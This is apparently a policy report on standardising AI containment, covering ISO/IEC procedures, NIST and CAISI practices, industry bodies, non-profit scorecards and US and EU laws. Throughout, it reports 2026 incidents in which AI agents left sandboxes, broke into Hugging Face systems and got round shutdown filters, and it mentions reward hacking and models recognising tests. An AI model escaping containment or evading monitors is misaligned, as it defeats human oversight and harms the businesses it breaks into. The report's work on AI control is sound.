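A proposal needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them must also promise to supply experts. At the enquiry and approval stages, two-thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. A vote against isn't counted if the country gives no technical reasons for it.

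No single country has a veto, but one may be able to delay a project until it is cancelled. Staff automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though the committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a personal and admittedly "jaundiced" view from a long-standing member of the security committee, says the new rules took effect on 5 October 2026. The member warns that a national body could deliberately cause such a delay by diverting a project into side issues.

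A standard can also take longer than the 36 months, which exclude up to 24 months of preliminary work and any time laboratories spend comparing their test results. A containment standard would need this comparison because two teams attacking the same sandbox might reach different verdicts.

A standard's first review is due within five years. If the committee confirms the standard then, the next review can be as much as 12 years away. Revising it sooner counts as a new project, with its own drafts and votes.

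### The faster routes

A committee can publish a technical specification when a subject is still developing. This type of document can contain requirements, and it needs only one eight-week vote on the finished draft, with a two-thirds majority. A publicly available specification is for urgent needs. It passes by a simple majority and lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into something else. (A third type, the technical report, is purely informative and can't contain any requirements.)

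An outside organisation can also bring ISO or IEC a finished document. The organisation first asks a committee to recognise it as a submitter, which takes an eight-week vote. A four-week vote on whether to consider the document follows, then the usual 12-week enquiry, for a total of 24 weeks of voting. But if the comments show that the text needs immediate changes, the adoption fails or the document goes through the ordinary stages. The submitter therefore has to resolve most disagreements before submitting the document.

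A technical specification looks like the best fit for containment because it would let a committee set requirements without claiming that the science is settled. One risk is that a developer could choose the least strict specification, since the rules allow competing technical specifications, as they do competing publicly available specifications.

### What SC 42 has already published

SC 42 used the technical specification route for its closest document, TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems. ISO/IEC (2024) define controllability as the property that lets a controller, who may be a person or another outside agent, intervene in how a system works. It depends on two conditions:

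1. The system can show its state to the controller.
2. The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and its state changes as a result.

TS 8200 has two features that would be useful in a containment standard. It treats the AI and the machinery that controls it as separate systems, so the AI never controls itself. It also classifies every uncertain state as unsafe, which would support a rule that a run must stop when its monitor fails.

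TS 8200 also has controllability levels, and it covers how control passes from one party to another, what resources that takes, and how to test that it works. Its stated scope does not mention networks, credentials or the theft of weights.

The difference shows in TS 8200's definition of an "out of control state", an unsafe state in which the system can't listen for or execute feasible instructions. OpenAI's September incident comes close to meeting this definition because the automatic shutdown failed. The Hugging Face attack may not meet it, because nobody tried to stop those agents while they were breaking in, and they might have been able to obey. Their state would still be unsafe under TS 8200 because it led to unwanted consequences, but a containment standard has to specify what an agent may reach before anyone tries to stop it.

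The document also relies on distinct states that last long enough to test. That suits a machine that is either running or parked. An agent halfway through a long programming task is harder to describe this way, because a step that looks ordinary may be part of an attack.

TS 8200 was still in its first edition, and Canada has adopted it as a national document, according to AI Standards Hub's *CSA ISO/IEC TS 8200*.

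SC 42 is now considering how to test generative AI. In April 2026 Singapore announced a proposal on benchmarking and red-teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8 (InDiplomacy, 2026). A common method for red-teaming models could help containment testers describe an attacker, but they would also need a method for attacking the sandbox around a model.

### The other candidates

SC 27, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information security, has more experience with attackers. It is responsible for ISO/IEC 27001, which covers how an organisation manages security, and for the international requirements for encryption modules. As is usual with management standards, a company can be certified to ISO/IEC 27001 and still leave a connection open. In April 2026, ISO listed a new SC 27 proposal for a security and privacy evaluation framework, on a 36-month track (ISO, 2026). SC 27 would be a natural partner for SC 42,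 because containment requires knowledge of both agents and attackers.

IEEE, the engineers' association, published a standard on fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, IEEE 7009, in 2024. A fail-safe mechanism brings a system to a safe condition when something goes wrong, so the standard is directly relevant to shutdown. But a contained agent may find a way out while all its components are working exactly as built. IEEE participants are also disproportionately American, which could make an IEEE standard harder to present as international.

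The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which is writing standards that companies will be able to use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, report that the European bodies will adopt some ISO and IEC standards directly but judged others inadequate for the Act. Much of JTC 21's work concerns high-risk uses such as recruitment, where human oversight, record-keeping and cybersecurity matter. It applies less well to an unreleased model that is attacking a replica network in its developer's laboratory.

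ETSI, another European body, has baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. They cover a system's life from design to disposal, including testing, monitoring, and the protection of models and data. ETSI issued them as a technical specification in 2025 and then as a European standard, EN 304 223. They are probably the closest of these documents to a list of security duties for an AI developer. However, they mainly treat the AI system as something to defend, whereas in a control incident the system is the source of the threat. The baseline is also the same for everyone, so it doesn't rise as models become more capable.

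In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, announced a focus group on how people and AI agents can identify one another and how agents can remain controllable, according to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* (2026). *UN standards body opens a working group*, from Compare the Cloud, says the ITU is concerned about agents that impersonate people or take unauthorised actions across connected systems. The group's work could help cover accounts and tokens, which Mitiga's co-founder found missing from the October practices. But focus groups only do preparatory work for standards. Critics have also accused the ITU of letting through poor or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies have stopped taking part.

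### Who takes part?

SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Its secretariat is American, and Wael Diab has chaired it from the start; ISO lists his term as running to the end of 2027. China hosted the first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024). China and the United States were both among the more than 35 countries expected at the Singapore meeting.

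China also has a large domestic standards programme. Its national AI standards committee, also called SC42, and a related coordinating group had identified 280 standards by July 2025, 83 of them national and 197 for particular sectors. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards work, says the standards cover topics including AI agents and safety. If ISO and IEC take years to write containment standards, China or anyone else could have its own rules first.

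*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* compares three possible groups of countries. Close allies could agree quickly on risk thresholds, but those thresholds would have little legitimacy elsewhere. A group that included the United States and China would be slower but better suited to standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. The third group, SC 42, has the broadest membership and the most legitimacy, but the paper rates it low on speed and expertise.

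That division makes sense for containment. American and Chinese developers could both benefit from a shared way to warn each other about an escaped agent. They are much less likely to compare the details of how they guard their weights, since each may see the other's government as the most likely thief.

Each country has one vote, but some have more influence than others. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that richer countries send much larger delegations, while countries in the Global South often abstain. Some big technology companies place experts on several national committees at once. One interviewee contrasted well-paid company staff who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another thought a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

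Even reading the published documents costs money. ISO/IEC charge 159 Swiss francs for TS 8200, which is negligible for a frontier developer but a noticeable expense for a volunteer who wants to compare ten such documents.

Wider participation also has a drawback. Some interviewees said that people who attended irregularly reopened questions the group had nearly settled. A containment committee would still need outsiders, because companies and their contractors bear only part of the harm from an escape. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and participants from the Global South. These grants would help people stay long enough to be useful.

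AI developers may be the most awkward absence from formal standards work. Interviewees described OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies as largely missing. These companies hold most of the evidence about how agents escape containment, so a committee without them would have to rely on press reports and whatever the companies choose to publish.

### What the Oxford interviews found

Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about one example, fairness in large language models. They chose people in varied roles, including staff of rival organisations as well as officials and companies that use standards, because those who write standards have an interest in writing more of them.

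Fairness turned out to be hard to standardise, partly because countries disagree about what it means. Under an American rule of thumb, a hiring process may be discriminatory if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the group with the highest rate. One interviewee said that a standard following this rule would be illegal to use in the UK. Fairness is even harder to standardise for language models, because they produce text for many purposes and companies update them often.

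Interviewees also said that few companies adopt international AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, is an exception. Roberts and Ziosi argue that adoption depends on what a standard is for. Railways need a common gauge so that their trains can run on each other's track, but an AI company can sell its product without following any safety standard, so it needs pressure from a regulator, a customer or the public to adopt one.

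Roberts and Ziosi consider three responses. Newer organisations could replace the formal bodies, as happened with internet standards, but internet companies had a commercial need for compatible systems. The formal bodies could use their faster procedures more, at the risk of weaker scrutiny and corporate capture. They prefer the third, in which formal bodies standardise well-established "trailing-edge" practices and work with more agile organisations on "leading-edge" technical questions. They call these organisations regulatory intermediaries, and include industry consortia and AI safety institutes among them.

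This may apply less to containment. Roberts and Ziosi say their case study was not meant to represent every issue, and containment differs from fairness because whether an agent reached an outside computer is a question of fact, with the same answer in every country. Countries can at least agree on what an escape is, though they may disagree about how much risk to accept.

The findings on adoption apply to containment almost unchanged, since two developers don't need matching sandboxes to do business. The point about speed also applies, and may be stronger, because a containment standard, unlike a fairness test, has to withstand a model that is trying to get past it.

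Their division of labour also fits the evidence from 2026. Checking that a closed network is actually closed, testing the shutdown and naming one person responsible for the boundary are all trailing-edge practices that a formal body could standardise now. Nobody has settled how strong an attacking model must be, or what to do when a model recognises a test. A committee that waited for agreement on those questions would needlessly delay the simpler rules.

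### Can a committee keep up?

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, was doubling every 4.7 months. Over *t* months, that means growth by a factor of:

2^(*t* / 4.7)

A 36-month project contains about 7.7 doublings, so the factor is roughly 200. If models could complete one-hour tasks when drafting began, they could complete 200-hour tasks, or five working weeks of work, by the deadline. The last column shows the result if each doubling takes twice as long.

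| Route | Months | Growth at 4.7 months per doubling | Growth at 9.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to adopt an outside document | 5.5 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Shortest full project, under the earlier rules | 9 | 3.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 18-month project | 18 | 14 times | 3.8 times |
| 36-month project | 36 | 200 times | 14 times |
| 36-month project with the full extension | 48 | 1,200 times | 34 times |

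The nine-month figure comes from a training chart in Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, and few projects are likely to manage it.

This calculation is based on one narrow set of tests and is not a forecast. The trend could slow down or speed up, and a task that takes 200 times as long is not necessarily 200 times as dangerous. Barriers don't become 200 times weaker, either. A gateway that correctly blocks every unlisted address will keep doing so however capable the agent is, until an agent finds a flaw in the gateway itself. Growth in capability is a bigger problem for clauses written with a particular attacker in mind, because a test that was demanding when the committee wrote it could be trivial by the final vote.

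The usual reply is to put stable performance requirements in the main text and keep the attack methods and numbers in annexes that change often, much as WHO keeps technical detail in separate monographs. For example, a rule that the attacking model must be at least as capable as the contained one would not need amending when a better model appears. ISO and IEC already tell committees to prefer performance requirements where possible.

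This is a good reply, but an ordinary annex would be slow to change. Amending one means going through much the same drafts and votes as a new standard, and after two amendments the committee has to publish a new edition. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) gave an amendment to its AI terminology standard a 36-month timetable, with publication planned for 26 October 2026. That amendment updates definitions, which should be easier to agree on than attacks.

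ISO and IEC have a quicker procedure for standards kept as databases. Anyone entitled to propose new work can request a change to one entry, and the committee does not treat a new entry as a new project. If each step lasts its usual or maximum time, a change takes about 28 weeks, during which the tasks in the calculation would grow 2.6 times. A list of attack methods might work as such a database, although the procedure still involves a formal vote by national bodies.

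The fastest arrangement would keep the list outside the standard. When an ISO or IEC document refers to another without giving a date, the latest edition applies. A containment standard could therefore cite, without a date, a test method that a faster organisation maintains, and that organisation could update the test within weeks.

But whoever controls the test method would largely control what the standard requires. An outside body under commercial pressure could make the test easier without changing the text that the countries had approved. The committee could guard against this by letting the outside body add attacks and raise the required strength on its own, but requiring the committee's approval to remove an attack or lower a threshold. A mistaken tightening would delay developers until the committee could correct it, but that seems acceptable because a mistaken loosening might go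 unnoticed until an agent escaped.

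## Could government institutes, industry or non-profits write it?

Government institutes, companies and non-profits have all begun to write containment standards. A government institute should probably write the test methods that a formal committee would be too slow to maintain. Such an institute can examine unreleased models and has no product to sell. In the United States that institute is CAISI, the AI standards centre inside NIST. It would need help from companies, which know more about how agents escape, and from non-profits, which are freer to criticise.

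### What CAISSI does

NIST is a measurement agency with no power to regulate AI companies. In *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, Edwards (2026) describes CAISI, a NIST centre that has since been renamed, as industry's main contact in the US government for testing, joint research and best practices.

In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government staff evaluate models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

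Few public bodies have that kind of access. But the evaluations focus on abilities and risks that matter to national security, and measuring what a model can do doesn't show whether a company's sandbox would contain it. To write a containment test, CAISI staff would need practice attacking real sandboxes, which companies would have to allow.

The centre does have experience containing models, because a government laboratory that runs a model without its safeguards has to contain it. The October practices drew partly on this experience, according to ExecutiveGov. CAISSI would have to follow its own standard, so there is good reason to expect workable requirements. The UK institute's incident in July suggests that government laboratories need a standard about as much as companies do.

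Edwards reports that in March 2026 the centre began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. These methods could also be useful for containment, since a company will hesitate to hand over network settings that could help a thief.

The centre also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which promotes agents that are secure and interoperable (able to work with other companies' systems). These aims can conflict, because each connection that makes an agent more useful is another channel to monitor.

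With help from its consortium of outside organisations, NIST had earlier sorted agents' tools by how much they can change and by whether the operator trusts the environment:

| | Read only | Limited changes | Wider changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Looking up documents in a chosen collection | Using one application | Writing code in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted environment | Researching a question online | Using a web browser | Using a whole computer |

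A standard could use this grid to describe the hazard it assumes. It would also need a check that the agent is in the row the operator assigned it to. In Irregular's tests, the companies believed their agents were in a closed environment, but the open connection had given the agents access to an untrusted one.

Much of the centre's other work has been to find out what is missing. In 2025 it held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI systems after deployment. The resulting report, NIST (2026), lists gaps, barriers and open questions, and records repeated calls for more guidance on how to monitor. The report is a sensible first step, but a company could not test a monitor against it.

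### From the May workshop to the October practices

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to get AI included in the standards, frameworks and technical equipment that incident response teams use. NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities, standards bodies and civil society.

At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (*AI Incident Management*, 2026) proposed dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems, such as theft of the model, and harm caused by the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. Their examples of malfunction included false answers, flattery that encourages a user's delusions, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

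An agent that leaves its sandbox fits neither category very well, because nobody has attacked it and it may not have harmed anyone yet. The October definition of a control incident covers such cases.

One panel that day discussed who is responsible for what when an incident involves agents. According to NIST's published agenda, one of the four panellists came from Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke into that company's systems two months later.

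NIST Internal Report 8621 summarises the workshop and sets out a road map. NIST plans to update its main incident guidance and review its guide to managing logs, which might then cover events in a model's life cycle and evidence for investigators. It also plans a community of interest that would run exercises and share lessons. MeriTalk notes that the road map sets no deadlines.

Some of the participants' requests in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* are ordinary standards work, such as common formats for incident reports and consistent terms for classifying incidents. Participants also warned that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. This limits the replay test that the agencies recommend before a restart. An operator can replay the recorded actions, but the agent may act differently if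 the operator runs it again.

The part of the road map closest to containment is Task Group 8 of the NIST consortium, which covers agent capabilities, monitoring and containment. It is for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. The road map lists the group as one NIST still planned to convene, but its members gave feedback on the October practices, so it must have been at work by then.

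CAISSI wrote the practices with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA. The practices came out 155 days after the workshop and less than three months after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack. ISO and IEC need 24 weeks (168 days) just to vote on adopting a document that someone else has already finished.

The agencies could move quickly partly because they did not need a consensus. They also left out most of the numbers, which are usually what committees argue about. The practices are voluntary, so a company that disliked one could ignore it and had little reason to fight over the wording.

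### Did they write it for the laboratories?

Mitiga's co-founder, who objected that the October practices were not written for the victims, also says in TechRadar that a handful of developers train these agents, while tens of thousands of businesses use them.

The membership of Task Group 8 is a likely explanation. People who run agents will naturally ask how to stop one, restart it and preserve the evidence, while a victim is more likely to ask who will call them, how soon, and which credentials to cancel.

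Outsiders also have evidence that developers lack. The co-founder points out that a developer can see what its agent wrote and which tools it called, but only the affected business can see what those calls did to its systems. He recommends that businesses keep their own logs where an agent can't access them and publish their near-misses.

The criticism is fair. He found accounts and tokens missing from the layers to monitor, though the practices do refer to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. NIST has also said that later phases may deal with agentic systems.

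Giving likely victims a place in the task group would be fairly easy. Hugging Face, the operators of public software registries and an agency such as Services Australia could comment on a draft. The guest list in May shows that NIST can invite such people.

### How independent is a government institute?

An institute can be independent of the companies but still answer to its own government. The testing agreements of May 2026, for example, built on earlier partnerships that the centre had renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. A later administration could redirect the work again. Governments also buy AI, including for military use, and may prefer a lenient test when they want it quickly.

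Secrecy is another risk. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the administration was keeping private a set of federal rules for advanced AI, and that smaller AI companies objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger rules, complained that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worried about burdensome regulation, called the arrangement a licensing regime behind closed doors.

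A complaint shared by groups with such different aims is probably right. The October practices are much better in this respect because anyone can read them.

CAISSI also has limited capacity. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would require the centre to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. Models could therefore be released without a completed evaluation if the centre had too few staff to meet its deadlines. A containment test would add to the centre's workload.

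One argument for government work, from the same review, is that the United States has only about five frontier developers, so a public body might assess them faster than a new industry of private assessors could. A small team with good access could also write a standard for so few companies.

### The British and Japanese institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests unreleased models. OpenAI credits AISI and its American counterpart with concrete improvements to OpenAI's systems, including safeguards against biological misuse, although this is the company's own judgement. AISI has also published an account of how its own agents misbehaved, which it could draw on in writing a containment standard.

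The AI Security Institute is also close to ministers. In September, the UK Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, the institute's new Vice-Chair, would advise the government's AI Taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). This may help the institute's advice become policy, but it makes the institute less independent of government.

Japan's AI Safety Institute has gone furthest in making containment something that can be evaluated. Its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) rates an organisation on how well it can observe what its AI system is doing and how well it can control the system when something goes wrong.

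| | Staff can observe the system | Staff cannot observe the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can control it** | The ideal: they find the problem and contain it quickly | They can act, but don't know the cause and may shut down too much |
| **Staff cannot control it** | They see the problem but cannot intervene | The most dangerous case |

The grid separates two of the failures of 2026 quite well. In September, OpenAI's staff knew within minutes that a model had got round its filters, but the automatic shutdown did not work, so the company needed a better shutdown mechanism. Anthropic needed better monitoring in January, because it could presumably have stopped its agents if anyone had noticed what they were doing.

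The framework would need a lot of work before it became a standard for frontier developers. The Japan AI Safety Institute wrote it for organisations that use AI in their business, and uses "containment" to mean limiting the damage after something has gone wrong. It offers little guidance on how strong a sandbox should be beforehand. The institute stresses in its summary that the document is not a list of best practices. The framework also explores letting an AI system judge how far an incident extends and how to limit it, which is hard to reconcile with the American advice against relying solely on AI to restrain AI.

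These institutes do exchange ideas. At NIST's workshop in May, Japan's AI Safety Institute proposed evaluating an organisation's readiness for incidents as well as its models. NIST's slides listed the Japanese framework among existing resources. The institutes also have a formal international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, the UK and Japan, but not China.

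NIST's documents may have wider influence than the network. The Japanese institute built its framework around NIST's incident guide, SP 800-61, and the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, aligned its *AI Incident Response* (2026) with the same guide. Both did this voluntarily, so if CAISI published a good containment test, other countries and companies might well adopt it without a treaty or a vote.

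### What industry bodies offer

The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own safety organisation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and its member companies fund and govern it. It publishes technical reports on matters such as safeguards and gives members a confidential way to exchange information.

At the NIST workshop, the Forum listed three kinds of information that members share: weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. An agent that leaves its sandbox during a test does not clearly belong in any of these categories. The list dates from May, before the disclosures that made the omission obvious, and the Forum could easily add a fourth category. This would be valuable because a company that had a near-miss could warn the others about a shared contractor or a weak piece of software.

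The Frontier Model Forum has no role in mandatory reporting, and its advice on the subject deserves some caution. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against deadlines that leave too little time for thorough analysis. This concern is reasonable, because early reports are often wrong, but it is also convenient for the companies that would have to report. A standard could require a short warning within a day or two and a full analysis later, which would address the concern without making victims wait.

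The Appia Foundation works on a later step. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it will turn international standards and existing frameworks into practical criteria that an outside assessor can check. The specifications are meant to be open and modular, so that evidence about a model, a data centre and an application can come from different organisations and still be combined.

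Containment needs that kind of work. If an ISO document required an operator to "restrict external connections", Appia could specify which connections to test, from where, and what the assessor should record. OpenAI has already said that a good outside evaluation of a model should disclose the system tested, the tools it could use, how testers drew out its abilities, what resources they had, and how they checked the results. A report on a sandbox could follow the same outline, describing the attacker instead of the model.

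OpenAI helped found Appia, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, hosts it. OpenAI's announcement does not identify the other funders or the people who would approve a specification. Who they are matters if Appia's criteria are to decide what a standard requires in practice.

A more ambitious industry plan became public in September 2026. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the three were working on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). By 28 September, the planned body was reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate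 themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

FINRA would be hard to copy, because most brokers that deal with the public have to join it and a federal agency supervises it. An authority that companies could leave at will would have much less influence over them. Meta may never join, since Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. A standard that covered three of the largest developers would still be worth having, but the others could save money by ignoring it.

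In early December several of the same companies backed a much softer text. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia went to Buckingham Palace for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One principle is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Every company can agree to this because each can decide for itself what is proportionate. The principles are not meant to shape regulation, and they include no containment requirements that could be tested.

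### Guidelight's scorecard

Non-profits can publish a standard and compare companies with it, whether or not the companies agree. Two former OpenAI researchers founded Guidelight AI Standards in May 2026. It has a standard called Control, and in August it scored Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI from 0 to 5 on six practices, using only public information.

According to Inc. Russia, the practices the organisation wants from developers include good logging and monitoring of models used inside the company, stopping a system after repeated violations, and bringing in independent auditors. The most important is a containment plan, which a company prepares in advance and activates when it detects a model trying to get round human control. The plan should cover which permissions to withdraw, who may keep working with the model and on what conditions, and when to shut it down completely.

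Most of the five companies had not published a containment plan. Press summaries of the scorecard disagree on the ranking, perhaps because some rank companies on the containment plan alone and others on all six practices. Inc. Russia, for example, puts OpenAI first for its readiness, and Anthropic and Meta last. For readers interested in containment, the separate scores are more useful than any ranking.

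The companies' replies show how little a score based on public documents can establish. Google objected that the scorecard did not reflect all its safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one. OpenAI described a procedure for withdrawing access, pausing work and shutting a model down, which it said it had already used. But its automatic shutdown then failed in September. Guidelight could have given OpenAI's plan full marks without learning of this fault.

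Companies may also have legal reasons to publish little. Lily Li, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI, told the same outlet that a company could be sued for misleading advertising if it breaks a very specific public promise. If she is right, a scorecard may favour companies that are more willing to take that risk. An outside reviewer could read the plan in confidence and publish only the score, but Guidelight would then depend on the companies' cooperation.

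Another scorecard shows how much the choice of questions matters. In July, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, the best overall grade of nine companies, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Seven reviewers assessed six broad subjects, including current harms and governance, using public data and information from the companies, though several companies did not answer the institute's survey. Both results can be right, because a company can lead on general safety and still rank near the bottom for publishing a containment plan, as Anthropic does.

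AVERI, another non-profit founded by a former OpenAI employee, is working on standards for auditors. Miles Brundage launched it in January 2026 to argue for outside audits of frontier models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

### How the three routes compare

| | Government institutes | Industry bodies | Non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months for general guidance; CAISSI's road map has no deadlines | Fast if members agree, but one reluctant member can hold up or weaken a text | Very fast; Guidelight had a scorecard within about three months |
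| Expertise | Strong on testing models, less proven on testing other people's sandboxes | The strongest, because members run agents every day | Often former company staff, with few facilities of their own |
| Independence | Good towards companies, weaker towards ministers | Weak | Good, if donors have no stake in the result |
| Confidential information | Unreleased models and classified testing, by agreement | Members' own records, to the extent they share them | None unless a company volunteers it |
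| International acceptance | Good among allies | Mixed, because the leading members are American | Depends on others choosing to use the work |

Access to confidential information should probably matter most in choosing who writes the standard, because a containment test has to reflect how agents have escaped. Guidelight can ask whether a company has a containment plan, but it cannot write a good test of a network it has never seen.

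A government institute and an industry body can both get this evidence. The institute has the advantage that a company can tell it about an embarrassing weakness without telling its competitors. But the company can also refuse, because the testing agreements are voluntary. (Whether a law should remove that choice is a question of enforcement.)

American leadership makes international acceptance harder. In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners for more than two weeks, on national security grounds. Foreign developers and governments may wonder whose security an American standard would protect. The term "super intelligence" won't help acceptance either. MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* reports that the presidential order gives the term the existing legal definition of AI, but a foreign reader could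 easily think that the October practices apply only to some future machine.

The UK government wants to use its G20 presidency to build a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would outline his ideas at a meeting in Florida in December. Adopting a common containment test would be a modest and useful step for such a coalition. Allied institutes could also run the comparison between laboratories that an ISO and IEC standard would need.

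### Would companies write the rules for themselves?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its rules that they serve the industry instead of the public. With containment standards, the developers might agree on weak requirements that they could all easily meet, or the largest developers might agree on expensive ones that a smaller rival could not afford.

One worry is that a well-funded company can send staff to almost every group that discusses containment, while Hugging Face or a volunteer who maintains a software registry will struggle to take part in one. OpenAI takes part in SC 42, NIST's consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, the Coalition for Secure AI, Appia and at least four other groups that work on standards. This is partly good news, because the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed had found the company largely missing from formal standards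 work.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent proposals from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found a variety of ideas without clear rules, and called for governance that includes more people. A company risks little by making vague proposals, because it can support regulation in public while it waits to see whether anyone writes a requirement that would slow it down.

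The usual argument for including the companies is that they hold most of the evidence, so a committee without them might write a test that an agent could pass and still be able to escape. Competition law is another argument for giving companies a formal process. If three rivals agreed privately on how long to delay their models, somebody could accuse them of collusion, whereas American law gives some protection to genuine standards work.

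This reply is right about the evidence, but companies can supply it without controlling the standard's text, just as expert witnesses testify in court without deciding the verdict. OpenAI itself argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that democratic governments should make the critical decisions on frontier safety, "not solely" the companies that build the models.

For containment, CAISSI could ask Task Group 8 for attack methods and records of past failures, then have its own staff draft the test. It could publish the draft with every company's objections, so that outsiders could see which companies had asked for a lower threshold and why. Likely victims would comment on the same draft. Non-profits such as Guidelight could then score companies on their test results, and the public would learn far more from those scores than from knowing whether a company has published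 a plan.

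## Who would enforce a standard and inspect containment?

Nobody yet enforces a containment standard. By December 2026, California and the European Union had laws in force on the risks of the most capable models, and New York's was about to take effect, but none sets a test that a sandbox has to pass. Outside inspectors mostly see what a developer agrees to show them.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

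The most direct way to enforce a standard is a law that requires companies to follow it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is weaker. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. If NIST published a containment test, developers would have to take a position on it, but they could explain why they preferred their own tests.

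When a company meets a harmonised standard, which a European body writes at the European Commission's request, EU regulators presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers. This presumption of conformity gives companies a reason to follow the standard. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to prove that its method is good enough.

A large buyer can also require a standard, as the US government does with encryption modules. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that governments write audits into their AI purchases, with the strictest terms for fields such as health and defence. But a buyer normally specifies the product it will receive, which doesn't include the sandbox where the developer trained the model. The contract would also have to cover the developer's laboratory.

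Private contracts already provide some enforcement. Anthropic can enforce its new terms for outside testers, but a company that an AI agent breaks into generally can't, because it didn't sign the contract.

Insurers could have a strong interest in sandboxes, much as boiler insurers had in boilers. That interest disappears if their policies exclude damage by AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' pending requests for such exclusions, and to require frontier AI companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI.

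Finally, a court can treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. California's legislature reduced the legal weight of compliance as it revised SB 813. The original bill gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Another version, included in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which an injured person could try to overturn. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit.

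The final version is the best of the three for containment. A certificate that guaranteed immunity would have protected a developer even if its network settings changed the day after the audit.

### What the laws reach

The 2026 incidents arose in training and testing, often with unreleased models, so a law about public products would have missed most of them.

| Law or text | Status in December 2026 | Reaches training and internal testing? | Containment requirement |
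|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force; signing the Code is voluntary | Partly | The Code lists sandboxes as a security measure but sets no test |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes, through rules on internal use | None beyond the developer's own framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Only if a company chooses an audit | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits start in 2028 | Presumably, as in California | Presumably none beyond the developer's own framework |
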